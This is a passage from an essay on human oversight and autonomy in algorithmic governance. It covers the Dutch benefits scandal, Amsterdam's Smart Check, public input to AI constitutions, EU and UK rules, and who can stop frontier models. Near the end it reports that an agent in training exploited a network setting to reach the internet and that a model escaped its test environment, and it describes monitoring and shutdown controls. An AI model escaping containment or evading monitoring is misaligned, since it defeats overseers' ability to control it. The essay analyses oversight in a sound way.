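Real human decisions don't necessarily protect people either. In 2019, the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

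These parents could make their case by sending in documents, lodging objections and going to court. But the tax office often demanded a full year's benefit back for a small mistake, such as missing paperwork. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court held that the law required this, so parents could still owe the entire sum even after convincing everyone that the mistake was small.

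Ashby's law describes the problem well. The officials and judges believed they could only leave the benefit alone or take all of it back, so even a sympathetic official or judge saw no way to act on what a parent said. The parents needed a different rule, and they got one only after lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had spent years on the case.

The algorithm was only partly to blame. The risk profiles affected whom the tax office suspected, but people wrote the repayment rule, and other people enforced it. A ban on solely automated decisions would have done little to help parents whose cases an official had read.

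### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out applications for social assistance that deserved investigation. Caseworkers already did this themselves, but the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of the resulting investigations. The department trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to score applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and how many addresses they had on file. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

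In the autumn of 2021, staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to the Pulitzer Center, its members remained unpersuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They thought scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, they also objected to the lack of democratic control over the city's use of algorithms.

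The city removed age and some other variables that the council had criticised, then continued the project. The city's data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others had approved it.

The council's worry about discrimination turned out to be reasonable. In a test in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by giving some past cases more weight than others. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The journalists, who obtained the model and data from the city, report that it also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to flag. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and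 produced fewer false positives, but the bias test was inconclusive. I find the journalists more convincing on performance, since they checked much of the city's analysis themselves.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check project. The elected city council agreed the following April, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists Smart Check as out of use. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

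The Participation Council therefore got what it had asked for, about 20 months late. openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" to the model's development and says that the city council's concerns reflected those of the participants. That is fair about the variables, because the developers changed the model in response to the objections. It is less convincing about the decision to stop, because the participants had very little influence over whether the city used the model. If the pilot had found no bias, the city would probably have kept going, as it did when the participants first objected. The alderman would probably have stopped Smart Check after a bad pilot even if the participants had loved it.

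Elected politicians seem to have had more power, though they became involved late. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, just before the pilot, and felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it. But Groot Wassink later said that if he had defended a biased algorithm, "there would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me". Pettit thinks the prospect of such criticism is one way citizens can control a government.

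The participants had the least influence over the agenda. Staff had worked on a fraud model for about two years before asking for advice, so the discussion was about that model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates thought the real problems were the rising cost of living, the endless paperwork and the city's distrust of people on benefits. Nobody had proposed an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but hadn't applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build one.

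Stopping Smart Check didn't make the system fair, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Van der Vliet said her group had always called the old system discriminatory. So a veto over the model would have given the participants what they wanted in March 2022 but wouldn't have addressed most of their complaints.

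The Participation Council stopped operating in 2024. Its members could advise the alderman and his staff, who were free to disagree. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes how another Dutch body for benefit recipients, the National Client Participation Council, and five other organisations sued the state over SyRI, a system that combined government data to look for welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the state had to stop using SyRI. The claimants only had to persuade a court that they were right about the law, so they could win without a majority or a friendly official. But a court can stop a system much more easily than it can design a better one, so people with van der Vliet's complaints would still need some part in policy.

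### Asking the public to write a chatbot's principles

Companies that make AI models have tried to involve far more people. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that the models use to judge which of two answers is better. The researchers wanted to know what would happen if members of the public wrote one.

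For the Collective Constitutional AI project, researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes the invitation they received, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on each other's statements and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas they thought training couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report crimes.

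To choose among these, they sorted participants into groups that voted alike, then scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. The sorting produced two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement that 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed with would score 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69 and miss the cut-off of 0.723, even with the support of about 89% of all participants. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and get in.

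*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the scoring gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto. But the scoring protects only minorities that are big enough, and vote consistently enough, to show up as a group. It would not protect people like the claimant, scattered among a thousand participants who have never claimed benefits.

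The researchers also took the cut-off from the company's own text, keeping 95 ideas because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95, which made the two easier to compare. About half of the concepts in the two versions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's version in all nine areas tested, and did about equally well at mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so participants couldn't be sure that their principles had caused the difference in the way they intended.

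Participants had much less effect on the product that people use. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the project, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles had not changed since May 2023. In Lovett and Zuehl's terms, the participants may have been joint authors of an experimental model, but hardly of Claude.

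In January 2026, Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which it describes as the "final authority" on its vision for the model. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects, in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), that the document neither mentions the public experiment nor incorporates any of its lessons. Abiri thinks the company has confused being open about its principles with having the public's authority for them.

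I think Abiri is right about authority but overstates the experiment's results when he treats 50% overlap as 50% divergence. The participants never saw Anthropic's full list, so they can't have rejected half of it. They may have left out many principles only because nobody thought to suggest them. To learn what the public would have changed, Anthropic would have had to show people its draft and ask.

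OpenAI came closer to doing this in 2025, although it showed people examples and not its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review between five and 20 prompts each. The participants ranked four possible answers to every prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec.

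The 80% figure doesn't quite measure public support for the Model Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain why its rankings matched people's. The company also chose the prompts, wrote or generated the answers, and asked people to judge each case without weighing one principle against another. Someone might prefer a permissive answer in one conversation and still oppose a rule that would produce millions of such answers.

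OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Proposals that affected the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec were less likely to succeed, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI had some good reasons for keeping the final decision, such as risks of mass manipulation that participants couldn't see in individual examples. But it could have asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges that it didn't. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

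## What oversight rules require and what each account would require

People who sue over an AI system or join a panel about it usually get involved after it has been built. Oversight rules can take effect earlier, because lawmakers can decide before a system goes into use what people must be able to do. But they rarely explain which people they mean or what idea of autonomy they rely on.

### Whose autonomy the rules protect

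Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to "high-risk" systems. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The benefits city's scoring model would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems on that list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

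Article 14 mostly treats autonomy as direct control and gives that control to the official, so the claimant benefits only if the official uses it well. Another article will let her ask the city to explain the model's part in a decision, but an explanation won't by itself change the decision. The Act also requires the city to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't specify how much time an official should have for each file, so the city could buy software with every feature Article 14 requires and still leave the official too rushed to use them.

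The 2024 convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, requires countries that ratify it to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout an AI system's life. Its explanatory report connects autonomy to people's control over how AI is used in their lives. This seems to offer the claimant far more than Article 14 does, but each country chooses its own measures, and a government might say it respects her autonomy just because it told her that a model scored her claim. The convention also calls for public discussion of important questions about AI "as appropriate", which could mean no more than voice.

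Britain has signed the convention. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on regulating AI, which *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) discusses. The committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system hasn't already shaped. This resembles the endorsement theorists' concern about whether a person's judgement is their own, although here the judgement is the reviewing official's.

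Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to act on their judgement and enough time to do so. Crick's tests for oversight are controllability, authority and contestability. Contestability concerns the claimant, who has to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge it, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. The official could pass the first two tests even if the claimant had no way to appeal.

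The committee's other recommendations go beyond review of single decisions. They include prior approval for high-risk systems, an independent oversight body, compulsory testing of powerful models, and a ban on very powerful systems that could cause widespread, serious harm. If Parliament adopted these recommendations, the public would have some indirect control over which systems exist.

In November 2026, two groups of advisers to the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk uses of AI proceed faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where a use is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Reversibility is a good test for the benefits city, because repaying a month's rent in April won't help a family that lost its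 flat in March.

The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. This could help Europeans govern themselves, which is autonomy in the old Greek sense. But replacing the city's American vendor with a European one would not keep the claimant from losing her rent.

*When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), by the non-profit institute DG Humana, asks whose agency the advisers have in mind. Its hypothetical example is a housing clerk who may change any applicant's place in a computer's ranking but has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each. The clerk can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants can't talk to the clerk. A rule that protected the clerk's power to move a name would do very little for the applicants.

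### What the city would have to do

Direct control would require more than Article 14 does. The claimant can't decide how much benefit she gets, because then everyone could award themselves the maximum. But she could decide whether the model scores her claim, as long as refusing didn't put her at a disadvantage. The city could check a random sample of people who refused, so that refusing wasn't a way to avoid checks. The official would have to approve all 40,000 payments, not just read the 200 files with the highest scores, since otherwise the software settles every case that nobody opens.

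Under Pettit's account, software could do most of this work. Voters would control the model's purpose and limits through the council, and claimants could correct particular decisions through a tribunal the department didn't run. Both groups would need published results to notice when something went wrong.

Who can change a decision matters less under an endorsement account. The city would have to tell voters how money recovered per hour became its goal, and somebody outside the department should probably write that explanation. The city would also have to offer voters an alternative, such as underpayments corrected.

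Meaningful participation would require that claimants and other residents be able to change the result together, even if none of them could do so alone. They would therefore need to take part before the city signed a contract. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council too late for that.

| Account | Who holds power | Over what | At which stage | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The claimant and the official | Whether the model scores her claim, and each payment decision | Before the decision takes effect | Does saying no settle the matter? |
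| Indirect or virtual control | Voters through the council, and claimants through an independent tribunal | The model's aims and limits, and decisions that go wrong | Before launch, and again as results come in | Do results change when people's preferences do, without anyone's favour? |
| Endorsement | Everyone whose goals the system may shape | Whether to keep those goals | Before adoption and at regular reviews | Would they accept the goals if they knew how these arose? |
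| Meaningful participation | Residents and claimants, through people they elect | Whether to use a model, and for what | While the council can still refuse | Could the group have got a different result? |

### Where the requirements conflict

Approving every payment would leave officials no time for anything else. At five minutes each, 40,000 claims would take about 3,300 hours a month, or the work of roughly 24 full-time officials. If the city instead set the model's aims and audited one claim in a hundred, about three officials could spend an hour on each of the 400 files, which is long enough to find out why someone's wages are irregular.

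However, an audit of 400 files leaves 99% of mistakes uncorrected that month. It could also miss a pattern that affects a small group. If 5% of claimants worked irregular shifts, a random sample would include only about 20 of them, so the city should deliberately include more. Auditing is better for improving the system, while approval is better, at least in principle, for protecting the person whose file is under review. A city that chose auditing would still need to give claimants a fast appeal.

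In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) treat anyone whose approval a process needs before it can produce a result as part of that process. An overseer stands outside it and can correct what it produces. This distinction favours auditing. On this view, an official who approves every payment as a matter of routine isn't overseeing anything. That helps explain why adding signatures often fails, though an official who reads the files can still catch mistakes.

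Experts and the public would also compete for the power to stop the model. An engineer who noticed that it was flagging every household on one street could stop it in minutes, while an elected panel might not meet for three weeks. But if engineers also decided when to restart it, unelected people would be making the city's policy. The city could let experts stop the model at once and require the council to hear from the panel before restarting it. This would work only if the city could pay people without the software in the meantime, because otherwise the engineer would have to either leave a faulty system running or delay 40,000 payments.

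Hearings slow decisions down. Suppose 200 investigated households each receive €800 a month, and 80 of them are found to have been receiving €200 too much. Paying everyone during a month of hearings would put €16,000 at risk, some of which the city could recover later. Withholding all payments would deprive the other 120 households of €96,000 they were entitled to, and the 80 of another €48,000. These figures are invented, but they would have to be very different to justify stopping payments before the hearings.

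Sometimes they would differ. If a gang submitted 500 false claims from one address, the money would be gone before any hearing, so the city would be right to freeze the payments immediately. It would then owe each claimant a hearing within days, with someone who could release the money. Speaking when it is too late to change anything can make people feel fairly treated, as Lind's students did, but it wouldn't help an honest tenant whose payments were frozen too.

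Participation may even undermine endorsement. Panel members who spent a year reading the department's reports could gradually adopt its goals and then sincerely approve of a model they would have rejected at the start. Replacing some of them every year would help, but the panel would lose people who had learned how the model worked.

### Better ways to intervene

Some of these conflicts would ease if people could do more than approve a result or shut the system down. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes "intervention interfaces" for this purpose. An intervention temporarily changes what an automated system does, and the system then resumes its work. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while preschoolers walk past, take the wheel to keep the car off the ground around a tree, or tell it to turn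 a little sooner this time. The interface should show what the system is doing, suggest possible steps, and make them easy to start, end and undo.

Herrmann extends this from machines to decisions about individual cases. The benefits official could reject a result, correct an income figure, or change the threshold for one claim. The official could also experiment, as a plant operator does in Herrmann's example. After getting a warning about a pump, the operator raises the threshold for warnings, then checks whether the new threshold would have missed pumps that failed. The official could similarly remove irregular wages from the score and see which past overpayments the model would no longer have found.

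This is a good answer to Ashby's problem of having too few responses, and the experiments might teach officials more about the model than any explanation would. But they would also give officials more power. An official who changes the threshold for every shift worker is making policy, so the interface should probably let officials test such a change and leave the council to decide whether to adopt it.

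Temporary fixes can also hide a lasting fault in the system. Herrmann acknowledges that if people have to keep intervening, someone should reconfigure or replace the system. The city could, for example, require a review whenever officials have corrected the same kind of mistake 20 times in a month.

Herrmann thinks people must be able to veto AI decisions in cases such as suspected benefit fraud, but gives the controls mainly to the system's operators. The claimant could have a control too. If contesting a decision kept her payments going for 30 days, she would have direct control over whether she was paid that month, which is what matters most to her then, and the city would still decide what she was owed.

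Even a good interface can't ensure that an overseer's intervention has an effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference. The researchers then changed the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more interesting, and sharing comments with other tutors gave them a sense of community. However, they were still unsure whether their work had any impact.

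The tutors had good reason to be uncertain, since the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first and used it to update the assistant only once. Eight computer science tutors can't represent every kind of overseer, and the stakes for their students were lower than losing a home. But the study does identify a problem that better screen design can't fix. If the benefits officials' corrections never reached the people who maintain the model, a better screen would make the corrections more pleasant to write but wouldn't get them to those people.

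### Oversight through relationships

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that regulators pay too much attention to the relationship between an AI system and the one person assigned to oversee it. Banks thinks the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people, such as those that professionals who use a system have with each other, with developers, and with the people their decisions affect. Professional expertise also comes from these relationships. Someone who gets a confident answer from a computer may stop asking colleagues, and so lose practice at being told they are wrong. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did on average.

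This applies to the benefits city. An official who sees three honest shift workers with high scores may think nothing of it, but five officials who have lunch together could notice that they have seen fifteen. The vendor's analyst already knows why these workers get high scores, but assumes that the officials know too. A monthly meeting might fix this more cheaply than new software, and if claimants attended, they could explain what their payslips look like.

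Banks's essay is a theoretical argument and doesn't test whether such meetings reduce mistakes. Colleagues can also reinforce each other's prejudices, and an analyst who is friendly with the officials may be slow to tell them the model is bad. The tutors valued the contact with each other and wanted to extend it to students, which gives the idea some support.

A more serious difficulty is that good relationships can amount to favouritism, as the claimant's polite notes show, so she would still need a right to appeal. Banks can accept this, since relationships and rights serve different purposes. The official learns about irregular shifts by talking to claimants, but claimants the official would rather avoid still need the tribunal's protection.

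### Who can stop a company's models

In the benefits city, the council could order the department to switch its model off. A company that develops the most capable AI models usually controls the off switch itself. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how it uses that control. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document, OpenAI separates research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It trains its most advanced models without internet access because it can't yet rely on them to behave as intended. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

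Deciding to give the order can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster switch would have shortened only the final step. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which gives up some direct human control in return for speed.

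OpenAI's staff therefore have much direct control over its models, and the public has none. Indirect control for the public is a more realistic demand than a share of direct control for everyone. If anyone could press the button, one person could halt work that almost everybody wanted, just as one voter could under Wolff's rule of unanimity.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives authority over safeguards to people whom voters can't remove. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

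OpenAI has sometimes used its power cautiously. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. OpenAI later decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. People who feared these models got what they wanted because OpenAI was willing, just as the subjects of Pettit's generous potentate got what they wanted because he was willing. To find out whether the public had any control, we would need a case where people wanted OpenAI to stop and OpenAI wanted to continue.

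Law can create that control. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the EU AI Act covers, and says its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. That is to its credit, but the company can withdraw whatever the law doesn't require. Compulsory testing of the kind the British committee recommended would stop some of these safeguards from depending on the company's goodwill.

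Some governments seem to want more of this power. In September 2026, heads of state issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In response, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) urged immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Brakel was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk.

To use any such control, people would need to know what is happening inside the company. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but its internal safety group settles disagreements about whether to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announces that four outside organisations will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. This should make it easier for outsiders to notice problems.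 An endorsement theorist would welcome it too, since people can't reflect properly on a company's goals if the company chooses all the facts they see.

OpenAI's Model Spec concerns a different kind of control, over how its models behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026, built around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and human agency. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that, under the new version, models should also cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. Human control over a very capable AI would be worth little without such cooperation, but a model that always lets the right people stop it gives control to whoever those people are.

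The Model Spec ranks the parties whose intentions count. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Suppose the benefits city built an assistant on one of these models. A claimant who typed questions into it would be a user, and the model should strengthen her ability to understand, choose and act for herself. If an official used the same model to summarise her file, the claimant would be neither developer nor user, so she couldn't instruct the model or object to its summary. She would have to rely on another of the five values, care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people the work affects.

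It is also unclear how well the models follow the document. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully reflect the new version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. A difficult case would be a claimant asking a city's assistant whether she should appeal, when the city has told the assistant to discourage appeals.

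Meaningful participation would have to start earlier, with the decision whether to train a model at all. No public panel could meet in 35 seconds, but OpenAI's reviews between research, internal use and release are natural points for a slower decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue the most advanced training runs. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. At present, OpenAI would largely be reviewing its own documents.

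A public regulator could hear the case instead. Company staff and automatic systems would keep the power to stop a model immediately, as the engineer does in the benefits city, and the regulator would decide whether training could resume. A panel of citizens would question the company and the outside assessors, and elected representatives would then set the level of risk the regulator could accept. Describing a weakness in a model's containment might help someone exploit it, so some evidence would have to stay secret, and a few panel members would need full access to it.

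Even this would leave out most of the people at risk. An escaped model could do as much damage in Peru as in California, but Peruvians don't vote for the officials who regulate an American company. For the Bolivians who breathe Peru's smoke, Stilz proposes an international commission to which they could appeal. Such a commission would suit the people at risk from AI better than a global vote. But it would need the power to keep a training run stopped, and governments racing each other have little reason to grant it.
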